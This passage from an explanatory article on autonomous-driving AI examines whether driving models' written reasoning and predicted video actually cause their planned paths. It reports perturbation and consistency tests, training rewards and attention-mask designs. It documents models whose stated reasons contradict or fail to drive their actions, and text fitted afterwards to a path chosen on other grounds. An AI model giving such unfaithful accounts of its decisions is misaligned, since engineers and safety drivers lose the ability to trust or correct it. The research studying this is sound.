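If negating the sentence moves the path by 0.9 m and paraphrasing it moves the path by 0.3 m, the change in meaning accounts for the 0.6 m difference. If the difference is negative, the edit moved the path less than a paraphrase did.

A distance in metres is hard to judge by itself, so the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. These are the average effects, as ADE in metres:

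| Change | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.005 |
| Filler | 0.440 | 0.194 | 0.027 | 0.098 |
| Mistake | 0.261 | −0.018 | 0.483 | 0.639 |
| Negate | 0.037 | 0.107 | 0.101 | 0.600 |
| Swap | 0.112 | 0.022 | 0.070 | 0.475 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

The ORION figures come from 799 DriveLM scenes, and the others from 349 driving events in PhysicalAI-AV, an NVIDIA dataset. For Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect of changing the meaning of the stated reasons came from rewriting the decision, which moved the path 0.639 m. That is about 19.5% of the 3.28 m that the path moved when the cameras were blanked.

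AutoVLA and ORION, by contrast, reacted more when the text was missing than when its meaning changed. Averaged over both models, deleting the text or replacing it with dots had 15.65% of the effect of blanking the cameras, while the three changes of meaning had 3.26%. Reversing ORION's stated decision moved its path no further than paraphrasing it did. ORION's planner receives a summary from the language model instead of the written words, so the sentence's meaning can more easily be lost. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on DriveLM as on PhysicalAI-AV, so the choice of scenes probably doesn't explain it.

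All three changes to the meaning of the stated reason altered Alpamayo 1.5's planned path, but deleting the reason had little effect, no more than paraphrasing it. This makes sense if the images and motion priors usually lead to the same decision as the stated reason. The reason is then a redundant cause, because falsifying it can change the path, but the car would normally drive the same way without it.

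### Removing the object that the model names

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove each object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from every camera view and frame in which it appeared. Software located and outlined the object, and people corrected the outlines. To help choose a removal tool, five people rated 100 edited samples from 1 to 5 for realism, how completely the object and its effects were removed, and how well the rest of the picture was preserved. ObjectClear, which also erases shadows and reflections, averaged 4.61, while the other two tools averaged 3.65 and 3.40. After the researchers discarded edits with visible traces, 157 objects remained for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

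The models then wrote new reasoning and planned new paths. None of the new reasoning treated the missing object as still there, but the new paths did not always match it. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had originally planned to nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left side of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

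The paper gives examples of such failures but no rate. The researchers also made no sham edits, since they removed only objects that the model had named. That comparison matters because, in the tests in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), vision-language models changed their decisions about as often when an irrelevant object was masked as when the real cause was masked, whereas people changed theirs only for the real cause.

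### Saying left and ending up on the right

An engineer can also check the stated reasoning without editing anything, by comparing it with the path the model planned alongside it. Manalu and colleagues took every scene in which a model's stated reasoning committed to moving left or right, and checked whether its path ended on that side. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes, or 93%. On PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes, or 46%, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Choosing sides at random would give 50%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points for 155 scenes, so Alpamayo 1.5's result is about what chance would produce.

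That looks damning, but it may partly reflect how the researchers measured direction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended 7.06 m apart at the median, which suggests that many of its statements were about turns at junctions. The examples from Alpamayo are nudges, small movements within a lane to get past something. On a road that curves with radius $R$, a car that has travelled a distance $s$ ends up about

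$$\frac{s^2}{2R}$$

to the side of the line it was originally pointing along. At 10 m per second, a car covers 64 m in the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo plan. On a gentle right-hand bend with a radius of 500 m, that puts it 4.1 m to the right. If it also nudges half a metre to the left, as it said it would, it ends 3.6 m to the right, and the test records a contradiction. With bends in both directions, a perfectly truthful model could score close to 50%. The car may also have returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the plan, which would hide the nudge even on a straight road.

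The median left and right paths of Alpamayo 1.5 ended only 0.01 m apart. If the car nudged half a metre in the stated direction and held its new position, the gap should be about 1 m, but with about 155 scenes, bends that move the end point by several metres could easily hide this gap. AutoVLA's result of 66 out of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV shows that the test can work on those roads, but not that it can detect a nudge.

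Mayumu and colleagues got the opposite result for Alpamayo-R1. They compared its text with its paths in 300 runs on 100 clips, and every stated nudge matched the path. They explain how they checked stops, slowing and turns, but not how they checked nudges, so a lenient rule for nudges may have produced the 100%. The two studies leave open whether Alpamayo moves to the side it says it will.

The mismatches in braking look more convincing, because bends in the road don't affect braking. Mayumu and colleagues found that only 62.1% of stated stops and 69.0% of stated decelerations matched the planned path. Some of the stops that failed may still have matched the stated action, because the test required the car to be almost stationary by the end of the plan. A car braking at 2 m/s² from 15 m/s needs 7.5 seconds to stop, so it would fail the test even though it was stopping as stated.

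A fairer test of left and right would change only the word "left" to "right" in the same scene, keep the random numbers the same, and measure how far the path moves to the right. The bend would then affect both paths equally and cancel out. The KAIST team made edits of this kind but reported only ADE and FDE, which ignore direction.

### How much should the words matter?

A defender of these models could reply that the images should matter more than the text, because blanking the cameras removes the lanes, the kerb, the traffic and every bend in the road, while editing the reasoning usually changes one decision. On this view, 19.5% is a respectable figure. It may even be desirable for a false sentence to have little effect on the path, since a safe planner would go by the cameras if they showed a pedestrian and the text described a clear road.

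Both points are good, so a small effect isn't necessarily a fault in the driving. But the text doesn't explain the braking if the planner would have braked for the pedestrian with any other text. In that case, the reason for braking lies in how the planner used the images, and the text is at best an accurate report from elsewhere in the network.

How far the path would have to move to follow the new text is a better yardstick than blank cameras. If a car's model has written "stop" and the car brakes from 10 m/s at 2 m/s², it stops after 25 m. If the text were edited so that the car should keep its speed, it would cover 64 m in 6.4 seconds, so following the edit would move the end of the path by 39 m. The rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo 1.5's end point by only 2.09 m on average. But changing a nudge from left to right needs only about 1 m, so an average over both kinds of edit could hide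 that a model follows the text when steering but ignores it when choosing a speed.

There is also direct evidence that one model responds to the meaning of its stated reasons. In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning on an empty simulated road. Each sentence changed the planned distance in the expected direction. A sentence about a car ahead shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by 0.39 m on average, one about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 m, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 m.

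When Nguyen and colleagues let the simulation run and inserted the sentence about the car at every step, the effect grew. After 5.9 seconds, the car was 20.1 m behind where it would otherwise have been. Motion priors probably help to explain this. If the sentence slows the car slightly, the model receives a slower speed history at the next step, and a model that tends to continue its recent motion will then slow further. The KAIST figures come from single plans on recorded drives, so they would not include any such build-up. However, the simulator's images differ from those Alpamayo was trained on, which may have made it rely less on the cameras, and Nguyen and colleagues regard their figures as upper limits.

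The same study confirms that ORION responds to something other than meaning. Inserting a passage that the model had written before braking shortened its planned path by 0.437 m. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense had nearly the same effect, 0.429 m, and repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect. Yet ORION's text agreed with its driving better than Alpamayo's did in most scenarios, so an engineer who only compared text with paths would have wrongly trusted ORION more.

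In another test of Alpamayo 1.5, *CausalDriveBench* replaced the model's reasoning with texts that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and the path stayed the same each time. The test used only one scene, so it shows only that the text can have no effect, which is compatible with an average effect of 0.6 m. The benchmark also found almost no correlation ($r = -0.1$) between how well 13 models answered questions about causes and how accurately they predicted paths. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

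Cercola and colleagues help to reconcile these results by separating speed from steering. They removed one of Alpamayo 1.5's inputs at a time on 120 recorded clips. Removing the motion history changed the planned forward distance about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect of all the changes. If blanking the cameras has little effect on planned speed, a reasoning effect that is only a fraction of that is very small. The cameras mattered far more for sideways movement.

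Part of the motion history's effect is legitimate, since a planner has to know its speed, so the researchers also tested whether the model would brake when it had to. In a reconstruction of recorded streets, they made the car ahead stop in 24 scenes where the model could avoid it only by braking. The model slowed by about 2 m per second more than it would have otherwise, but still hit the car in 13 of the 24. It was capable of stopping, since it avoided all 24 collisions without retraining when the researchers gave its trajectory generator the exact position of the obstacle and pushed it towards stopping in time.

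In a related test, they placed a stopped vehicle 8 m ahead and turned it from facing along the lane to standing across it. The share of the model's texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle also changed the images, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Still, a safety driver reading the texts after the turn would almost always see a call to stop, even though the car's plan had hardly changed.

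## Can training tie stated reasons to driving?

Developers can reply that the links between stated reasons and driving were weak in the DriveMind and KAIST tests because of how those models were trained, and that better training would strengthen them. They have a good explanation of what ordinary training gets wrong, and several competing ways to fix it.

### Why ordinary training doesn't need the words

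A recorded drive has one path for each moment, and the labels pair it with one decision. Zhang and colleagues, who developed Commit2Drive, prove that such data can't force a planner to use the decision. Let $x$ be the scene, $c(x)$ the decision in its label, and $P(x, c)$ a planner that turns a scene and a decision into a path. Now define a second planner:

$$P'(x, c) = P(x, c(x))$$

$P'$ computes the decision from the scene and ignores the decision it receives. On recorded drives these two decisions always match, so $P$ and $P'$ output identical paths and get identical training losses.

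In the van scene, the label is "yield" and the recorded car slows. A planner that slows because of the word does no better in training than one that slows because of the images or the car's falling speed. Training also never tests how the planner would drive if the text were "keep your speed".

The proof shows that a planner can ignore its text, but it doesn't show that it will. Using the word "yield" might be easier for a network than detecting a half-hidden pedestrian, but continuing the car's recent motion is often easier than either.

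### Rewarding text that matches the path

In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA rewards the model when the behavior described in its text matches the path it plans. During reinforcement learning, the model produces several pairs of text and path for the same scene, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program converts each path into simple motions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and extracts the intended behavior from the text. The reward is 1 if the two agree on both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the text.

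NVIDIA tested this on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference text:

| Rewards used | ADE | Reasoning grade | Agreement | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reasoning | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Reasoning and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Reasoning, agreement and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

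Rewarding only the reasoning improved the text but made it agree less with the path. Adding the agreement reward reversed that drop in agreement and also made the paths more accurate, so training can change how well text and path match. However, the agreement score was likely to rise because it measures much the same thing as the reward. The reward also applies to a path that the language model writes as tokens, whereas in the car a separate action expert produces the path, so the agreement has to carry over to the expert's path.

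### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

Foutter and colleagues argue that agreement between text and path is too weak a goal. They distinguish faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action, from functional reasoning, which improves the driving whether or not it is faithful.

The researchers first checked whether stated reasons and driving improve together. For 200 recorded moments, an annotator compared the reasons NVIDIA's Alpamayo model gave before and after reinforcement learning, judging whether they differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version of the model had planned the more accurate path.

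Sideways accuracy improved most reliably when the later version's text was better. But it also improved in some cases where neither text fitted the scene, and in some where the earlier text was better. When the two texts were of similar quality, the later version did about equally well on distance along the road whether or not they fitted the scene. Foutter and colleagues reasonably call the link inconclusive, because they divided 200 cases from one annotator into six groups. The comparison also can't show whether either version used its text, because nobody changed the text.

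### Pinocchio's five checks

Their remedy is Pinocchio, a network that checks a driving model's reasoning for contradictions. It treats the reasoning as a chain. From the observation $o$, the model writes a description of the scene $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a manoeuvre $z_3$, and then plans the trajectory $a$. In a perfectly faithful model, each step would depend only on the one before:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1)\; p(z_3 \mid z_2)\; p(a \mid z_3)$$

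Taken literally, this is too strict for driving. The manoeuvre "yield, keep lane" doesn't include the fact that the pedestrian is 17 m away, so a planner given nothing else couldn't determine where to stop. Foutter and colleagues' own planner still has access to the images when it plans.

Pinocchio makes five checks on the chain. The table gives a possible failure of each in the van scene, along with Pinocchio's accuracy, averaged over consistent and inconsistent examples:

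| Check | Example of a failure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Images and description | The description says the kerb is empty | 81% |
| Description and justification | The description mentions only a van, but the justification cites a cyclist | 78% |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification calls for slowing, but the manoeuvre is to keep speed | 94% |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The manoeuvre is "yield", but the path is 5, 10, 15 and 20 m | 88% |
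| Justification and trajectory | The justification calls for stopping before the pedestrian, but the path only slows slightly | 90% |

The last check catches paths that match the named manoeuvre but not the reason for it. For example, slowing slightly might count as yielding, but it would not keep the car from reaching the pedestrian.

Foutter and colleagues argue that passing all five checks is necessary for faithfulness, because if each step produces the next, every pair should make sense together. The argument holds only if the model also reasons sensibly. A network that mistook a litter bin for a pedestrian in its text would fail the first check even if that text caused it to brake.

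They also say that passing the checks isn't enough to show that the stated reason caused the driving. A model that slows only because the car was already slowing still passes every check if it describes the pedestrian, says the pedestrian may step out and chooses "yield".

### What the critic's reward achieved

To train Pinocchio, Foutter and colleagues collected 40,000 examples of reasoning, including some they deliberately corrupted. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each step as consistent or inconsistent. On a sample of 100 examples, Gemini matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. A smaller vision-language model with 4 billion parameters then learned to reproduce Gemini's labels.

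The researchers used this critic to reward a driving model during reinforcement learning. With $a^\star$ for the human path, $c(u,v)$ for the critic's probability that steps $u$ and $v$ are consistent, and $\lambda_{u,v}$ for the weight of each check, training maximises the average of

$$-\mathrm{ADE}(a, a^\star) + \sum_{(u,v)} \lambda_{u,v} \log c(u,v)$$

If the critic gives all five pairs a probability of 0.9, the sum is −0.53 with every weight at 1. If one pair falls to 0.1, the sum becomes −2.72. That single contradiction carries the same penalty as an extra 2.2 m of ADE.

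They trained the model on about 100,000 scenes from the US and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany, with Gemini judging the consistency:

| Reward | ADE | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Accurate path | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Similarity to reference reasoning | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio and accurate path | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

The paper's reported gains of 4% and 18% are the percentage-point differences between Pinocchio's score of 61.4% and those of the two other rewarded models. On new US scenes, Pinocchio had a smaller lead over the model rewarded for similar reasoning, 64.8% against 62.4%. That model did better than Pinocchio on the two checks that compare the description with the images and with the justification. Pinocchio's advantage came from matching the trajectory to the manoeuvre and to the justification.

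Gemini provided both the critic's training labels and the final scores, so part of the improvement may come from learning what Gemini scores highly. Average displacement error (ADE) was about 4% worse than with the path reward alone.

Foutter and colleagues then tested the models on rare hazards. They used Gemini to add fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, and to judge whether the text and the path each responded properly. Gemini also judged whether the driving model had recognised the hazard and responded because of it. The model trained with Pinocchio met this last standard in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, a reported 1.6-fold improvement. That is about five scenes against three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

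Scored separately, the Pinocchio model's path responded properly in about 21 scenes and its text in about 12. In about 16 of those 21 scenes, the stated reasoning didn't properly account for the path's response. Even after training for consistency, this model's text did not reliably explain why it reacted to something unusual.

### Revising a draft plan

*Counterfactual VLA* (2025) introduces CF-VLA, a model that first drafts a sequence of manoeuvres in words. It then reasons about what would happen if the car carried them out, revises them, and turns the revised version into a trajectory. In the van scene, the draft might be to keep a steady speed. The model would then reason that the car would reach the pedestrian in 3.4 seconds and that the pedestrian may step out, and it would revise the plan to slow down.

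After the draft, CF-VLA writes either "Action:" and continues, or "Thinking:" and reflects on the draft. It learns which drafts need checking from training data that mixes examples with and without reflection.

A network trained on many examples of corrected drafts could write a poor draft, such as "keep speed", and then correct it to "slow down", while the images and motion priors determined the path all along. So the correction alone doesn't show that the reflection mattered. An engineer could test whether it did by replacing the reflection with one that approves the draft. If the car still slowed, the original reflection was not needed to make it slow.

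### Text that describes a path chosen on other grounds

All of these methods share a weakness, which is that a model can earn the reward for agreement by changing its text to fit its path instead of the other way around. Writing the text first doesn't prevent this. If the car is already slowing and the network is going to keep slowing it, the network can predict that while it writes and cite something in the scene that would justify slowing.

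To expose this, an engineer has to edit the stated decision and have the model plan again. Tang and colleagues add that changing irrelevant text should not change the action. They also caution that the new text must be plausible for the scene, because a planner may react oddly to nonsense. They advise checking for the right kind of change, such as yielding instead of driving on, without expecting the path to match the text to the metre.

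*Alpamayo-R1* measures agreement, and Foutter and colleagues tested their finished model by editing scenes. They also trained one comparison model with a reward based on swapping its reasoning, but it passed all five checks only 43.9% of the time, about as often as the model rewarded for accurate paths. This is weak evidence of whether the swaps worked, because a text can influence the path without passing the checks. The KAIST team ran the text-editing test on Alpamayo and found a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues ran it on Commit2Drive and two other models, including SimLingo.

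### Several futures for the same scene

SimLingo addresses the problem with recorded data more directly. Renz and colleagues point out that if each scene has only one path, a model can infer it from the images and ignore the instruction. They simulated many paths from the same moment in CARLA and wrote an instruction for each, such as slowing down, changing lanes or driving towards a traffic cone. Because the images are the same each time, the model needs the instruction to tell which path is correct.

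Some of the instructions would cause a crash if the car followed them, but the model only has to predict the path. The simulator never carries it out, which is why Renz and colleagues call the task Action Dreaming. In a separate setting, the model learns to refuse unsafe instructions.

This training raised the success rate at following instructions from roughly 25% to 73%, but it didn't clearly improve ordinary driving. SimLingo normally writes a commentary before it plans, and Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant driving benefit from the commentary either.

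Zhang and colleagues then tested whether SimLingo also follows its own commentary. They replaced the commentary with one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and checked whether the new path matched. They ran similar tests on Commit2Drive and on MindDrive, the model it builds on:

| Model | Text or decision that the researchers set | Path followed it |
|---|---|---|
| MindDrive | The model's own speed decision | 27–30% |
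| SimLingo | The model's own commentary | 32% |
| SimLingo | An instruction | 94–100% |
| Commit2Drive | The model's own speed decision | At least 99% |

A planner that ignored SimLingo's commentary would score 25% on average, because its unchanged path would match one of the four decisions. The commentary therefore had only a small effect on which decision the path matched. However, replacing "slow down" with "accelerate" in the commentary raised the speed at the end of the plan by 3.1 m/s on average.

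SimLingo followed instructions almost every time, so it could turn words into paths. In training, the instructions varied within a scene, so the model learned to use them to choose a path. It didn't need to use the commentary, which always described what the expert driver was doing.

### Making the decision a commitment

Commit2Drive applies the idea of several futures to the model's own decision. The model states one of the same four speed decisions and a target, such as "slow down to 3 m/s". A fixed rule can identify the decision in any three-second path. The decision is "stop" if the final speed is below 0.5 m/s. Otherwise, it is "slow down" or "accelerate" if the speed changes by more than 1 m/s, and "keep speed" if it changes by less.

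For each recorded scene, a program keeps the driver's route but changes the speed to create a path for each of the other decisions. It rejects paths on which the car would hit another road user or break certain traffic rules. More than three quarters of the scenes still have at least two acceptable decisions, and the planner has to learn the right path for each decision. A planner that ignores the decision can't do this, because the images are the same for every decision in a scene.

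Commit2Drive also converts the decision and its target into a code that represents a particular change of speed, and passes that code to the planner. In MindDrive, the decision selects one of seven candidate paths, but on 86% of the frames tested, all seven amount to the same decision. Paths for different decisions end 8.38 m apart on average in Commit2Drive, compared with 0.51 m in MindDrive.

On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's stated decision differed from its planned path in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive. Training on alternative paths accounted for much of this consistency. Without it, the decision and the path still agreed in 75% of frames, but when researchers set the decision, the path followed every choice they tried in only 32% of frames. Measuring only agreement would therefore have greatly overstated how much the decision affected the path.

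This is the best evidence that training can make a planner depend on what the model states, but that dependence means a wrong decision will usually produce a wrong path. The planner accelerated almost every time the researchers told it to, including in scenes where the program had rejected accelerating as unsafe. When the model is driving, its safeguards rule out keeping speed or accelerating at a red light, but they don't check whether a decision would lead to a collision with a pedestrian.

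The stated decision also differed from the car's actual motion over the next 2.5 seconds in 52.4% of frames, because the model keeps making new decisions. SimLingo's rate on the same routes was 19.4%, even though its commentary often disagreed with its plan. A passenger would therefore learn more from SimLingo about what the car was about to do.

Commit2Drive ties only the speed decision to the path, not the reason for the decision. If it reports a pedestrian by the van and decides to slow down, changing the decision will show that the decision controls the car's speed. An engineer would still have to remove the pedestrian from the scene to find out whether the pedestrian led to that decision. CW-Net goes further because its named concepts determine which path it chooses.

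## Does the predicted video show what the driving model expects?

Suppose Wayve's GAIA-3 generates a video in which the pedestrian by the van steps out, and a car running Wayve's driving software slows down at the same spot. The video doesn't establish why the car slowed, because GAIA-3 wasn't driving. GAIA-3 generated the video from its own weights, and the driving network may have encoded only a parked van. Simulators like GAIA-3 and the Waymo World Model can show what might follow from a planned path, but not why the driving model chose it.

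World-action models predict the scene and plan the path in one system, which supporters of predicted video can cite in its defense. But the forecast and the path can be connected in several ways, and in some of them the path can't depend on the forecast.

### Where the forecast meets the path

The smallest step beyond using a separate simulator is to feed the driving model's latents into the simulator, which GAIA-2 allows. Russell and colleagues describe these latents as a compact record of the car's action, the road layout and the other road users.

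The simulator fills in whatever the latents leave out, so one video with a pedestrian in it is weak evidence. An engineer could make 20 videos from the latents of the van scene and 20 from the latents of a similar street with no pedestrian. If a pedestrian appears beside the van in 18 of the first set and 3 of the second, the van scene's latents probably encode a pedestrian, though this wouldn't show that the planner used that information.

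Epona, a model from 2025, encodes the recent images and motion once, and separate parts of the network use those shared features to generate the trajectory and the next frames. If its video shows the pedestrian stepping out, the shared features probably contain information about the pedestrian. The part that plans may still not use that information, just as a VLA can plan without accounting for a pedestrian that its own text mentions.

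*DriveWAM* (2026) makes planning depend on the forecast. A pretrained video generator predicts latents for the coming frames, and the network then infers the car motion that would fit them, a step called inverse dynamics. If the van grows quickly from one predicted frame to the next, the car must be approaching it quickly. Because the latents come from a video generator, an engineer can decode them and watch the forecast the planner received.

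This is the strongest case for predicted video as an explanation, but it leaves part of the decision unexplained. The predicted frames already show the view from a slowing car, so much of the decision to brake happens inside the video generator. The engineer still has to find out why the generator predicted slowing, for example whether it was because of the pedestrian or because the car was already slowing.

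A planner can also use forecasts to compare paths. The model in *DA-WAM* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes many candidate trajectories and predicts a separate latent for each. A scorer rates each candidate using its latent, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. In the van scene, videos of the forecasts for braking and for driving on would show the consequences that the planner compared, but DA-WAM predicts only latents and has no way to turn them into pictures.

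A recording shows only what happened after the human driver's path, so training teaches the model to match a recorded future only for the candidate path closest to the driver's. For the other candidates, training checks the safety and progress scores but not the predicted scene. The scorer also receives the current scene and the candidate path directly, so it could rely on those instead of the predicted scene.

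Zhong and colleagues tested their model on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives in which other road users keep to their recorded paths. Each planned path gets a score out of 100 that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort. Human drivers score 94.8. The model scored 93.46 with a separate forecast for each candidate path and 93.31 without any forecast. Chance could account for much of that difference. When Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ForeDrive*, retrained another planner from three random starting points, its scores ranged from 89.7 to 89.9.

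Giving every DA-WAM candidate the same forecast lowered the score to 92.81, below the score with no forecast. A shared forecast can't show that braking is safe while driving on is not.

Other models use prediction only in training. In *ReDrive*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an image encoder jointly on planning the path and predicting features of the future scene. They then freeze the encoder and the predictor, run the predictor on the planner's own paths, and penalise the planner when the predicted features differ from what the recording shows. The full training procedure added 3.5 points on NAVSIM. The car drives without the predictor, so it makes no forecast to watch. An engineer could run the predictor afterwards, but its output would have played no part in the car's decision.

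*VITAL* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded future images to design the code in which the planner expresses a path. One part of the code represents motion visible in the images, and the other corrects the remaining error. On the road, the planner predicts both parts from the current image, the car's motion and the route command, without generating future images.

They also measured how much of the car's path can be recovered from future images. Even with the recorded future as input, their reconstruction of the path had an ADE of 12 cm and an FDE of 22 cm, so a perfect video would still leave out some detail. Errors of this size matter beside a kerb, but they are small compared with the 6 m difference between braking for the pedestrian and driving on.

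### How an attention mask decides what the path can use

In many world-action models, the trajectory and the predicted future are both sets of tokens in one transformer. An attention mask specifies which other tokens each token may read. With $s_{ij}$ for how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, the weight that $i$ gives to $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + m_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik} + m_{ik})}$$

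where the mask $m_{ij}$ is 0 if $i$ may read $j$ and $-\infty$ if it may not.

Suppose a trajectory token has a relevance score of 2 for a predicted-future token that shows the pedestrian stepping out, 1 for a token from the current image and 0 for the car's past motion. Without a mask, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If a mask blocks the future token, the weights become 0%, 73% and 27%.

Unlike a small attention weight, a weight of exactly zero proves that no information passes through that connection, because it multiplies whatever the token carries by zero. The engineer only has to check that the information can't arrive indirectly. If current-image tokens could attend to the future tokens, the trajectory could pick up the forecast from the current-image tokens one layer later.

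Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SimWAM*, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Metis*, use masks that stop the path from reading the forecast. In SparseWAM, Yang and colleagues allow it. *PHYSWAM* (2026) generates video, depth and the car's motion together, and each can read the others. The four models cover every combination:

| Model | Can the path read the forecast? | Can the forecast read the path? |
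|---|---|---|
| SparseWAM | Yes | No |
| PHYSWAM | Yes | Yes |
| Metis | No | Yes |
| SimWAM | No | No |

Metis's video can show what the model expects to happen if the car follows its plan, which helps catch a bad plan. But like the commentary that LINGO-2 usually wrote after choosing an action, the video can't have influenced the plan. *SV-WAM* (2026), which uses cameras all around the car, has the same kind of mask.

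SimWAM's video is easier to misread. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a pedestrian enters a crosswalk, the predicted frames anticipate the pedestrian's movement, and the planned path has the car slow smoothly to give way. The mask prevents those frames from affecting the path, so the two agree either because both draw on the current image or because both continue the same trend. An engineer would naturally misread that agreement as evidence that the car slowed because the model expected the pedestrian to cross.

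In PHYSWAM, the forecast and the path can influence each other, because the model starts with noise for the video, the depth and the motion and refines them all together. Suppose the finished video shows the pedestrian stepping out and the planned path has the car braking. The pedestrian may have led to the braking, or an early draft of the path may already have included braking and the pedestrian's step may have been generated to fit it.

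PHYSWAM's training also includes a penalty that ties the generated depth to the generated motion. The penalty uses both to place each visible point in the scene, and compares the result with lidar measurements. If a wall is 30 m away and the car moves 9 m towards it, the generated depth after the move should be 21 m. The penalty makes the forecast and the path agree better geometrically, but as with text and trajectories, agreement doesn't show which one affected the other.

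The video can also leave out an event that the model predicted, because of how PHYSWAM chooses its final path. It generates several futures, each with a path, and selects a representative path using only the distances between the paths. Suppose it generates 20 futures for the van scene. In 6 of them the pedestrian steps out and the car stops at 14 m, and in the other 14 futures the car drives on to 20 m. If the rule picks the path with the smallest total distance to the others, measured at the end points, a steady path has a total of 36 m (6 × 6 m) and a braking path has 84 m (14 × 6 m). The car therefore drives on, and the video for the selected path shows an uneventful street. The engineer would have to look at the rejected futures to see that the model had predicted a crossing.

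### Why fast planners don't read the forecast

Generating future frames may take too long for a moving car. Metis takes 1.38 seconds to plan when it also generates video and 0.17 seconds when it doesn't, partly because the faster setting uses 2 refinement steps instead of 10. At 5 m per second, the car would travel 6.9 m during the slower calculation and less than 1 m during the faster one. The NAVSIM scores are almost the same, 89.0 with video and 88.9 without. The mask prevents the model from using the generated video to plan the path, so the use of that video can't explain even this small difference.

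Zhao and colleagues trained SimWAM with three different masks to see what the path loses if it can't read the forecast:

| What the mask allows | NAVSIM score | Planning time |
|---|---|---|
| Path and forecast read each other | 90.2 | 1,512 ms |
| Path reads forecast | 90.1 | 1,499 ms |
| Neither reads the other | 90.3 | 518 ms |

The path got no worse, and Li and colleagues even found a benefit from cutting the link. On NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, which uses an extended score, Metis scored 31.6 with its own mask and 28.0 when information could pass both ways between the path and the forecast. They suggest that noise from video generation can interfere with planning. Robotics researchers had already tried this approach in *Fast-WAM* (2026), which trains on future video and drops the video branch when the robot acts.

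Learning to predict video still helps. SimWAM scored 88.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained its video network only through the planning task, and 90.3 when the network also had to predict future frames. They also trained simple probes to predict the motion of surrounding vehicles from the network's features for the current image. The probes were more accurate after the video training, so those features contained more information about what would happen next.

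This is a better argument for predicted video than the video itself. A SimWAM planner may well act on expectations about the pedestrian that are present in the current-image features. But a probe shows only that this information is available, and the planner may use it quite differently from how a video generated from the same features expresses it.

Yang and colleagues object that SimWAM and Metis turn the world model into a training aid and can no longer predict possible futures before acting. Judging by the NAVSIM scores, this reduces driving quality only slightly, at least in tests where other road users don't react to the car. The bigger drawback is that the car's decisions are harder to explain, because an engineer can no longer treat the forecast as a step in making them.

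In *RISE* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the model decides how far ahead to predict in each scene. After each prediction step, it estimates whether another would improve the plan enough to justify the computing time. In some scenes it plans without predicting at all, so before treating a video as part of the decision, an investigator would need a record of how many steps the model took.

RISE also adjusts the forecast before planning. A separate network estimates the risk in the predicted latents, and RISE changes them slightly to reduce that estimate. An engineer who decoded only the original forecast would therefore see a future that looks somewhat riskier than the one the planner used.

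### When the forecast itself is wrong

If a planner does use its forecast, errors in the forecast can become errors in driving. A world model trained on recorded driving is especially likely to err about what happens if the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Human drivers usually brake in time, so the recordings contain many pedestrians who cross safely in front of a slowing car and very few who are hit. The model may therefore show the pedestrian waiting, or another driver swerving out of the way, as GAIA-1 did when its car steered into oncoming traffic. A planner that relied on such a forecast could rate driving on as safe.

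Lu and colleagues tried to supply the missing accidents with a video generator, Wan 2.7. They gave it real frames from NAVSIM and nuScenes and descriptions of hypothetical incidents, and it produced ten-second clips of them. People removed badly distorted clips, marked when each incident began and noted whether the car with the camera had caused it. This left 7,445 clips for training and 1,511 for testing. The clips make the training data less one-sided, but they depend on how the generator depicts crashes, which may be wrong.

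A forecast can also look right but change little when the car's action changes. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) attributes this to training, which teaches the model to predict what followed the recorded action but never checks whether a different action would have explained the same future less well. Such a weak response is a serious fault for a planner that compares braking with driving on, because both options would appear to lead to nearly the same future.

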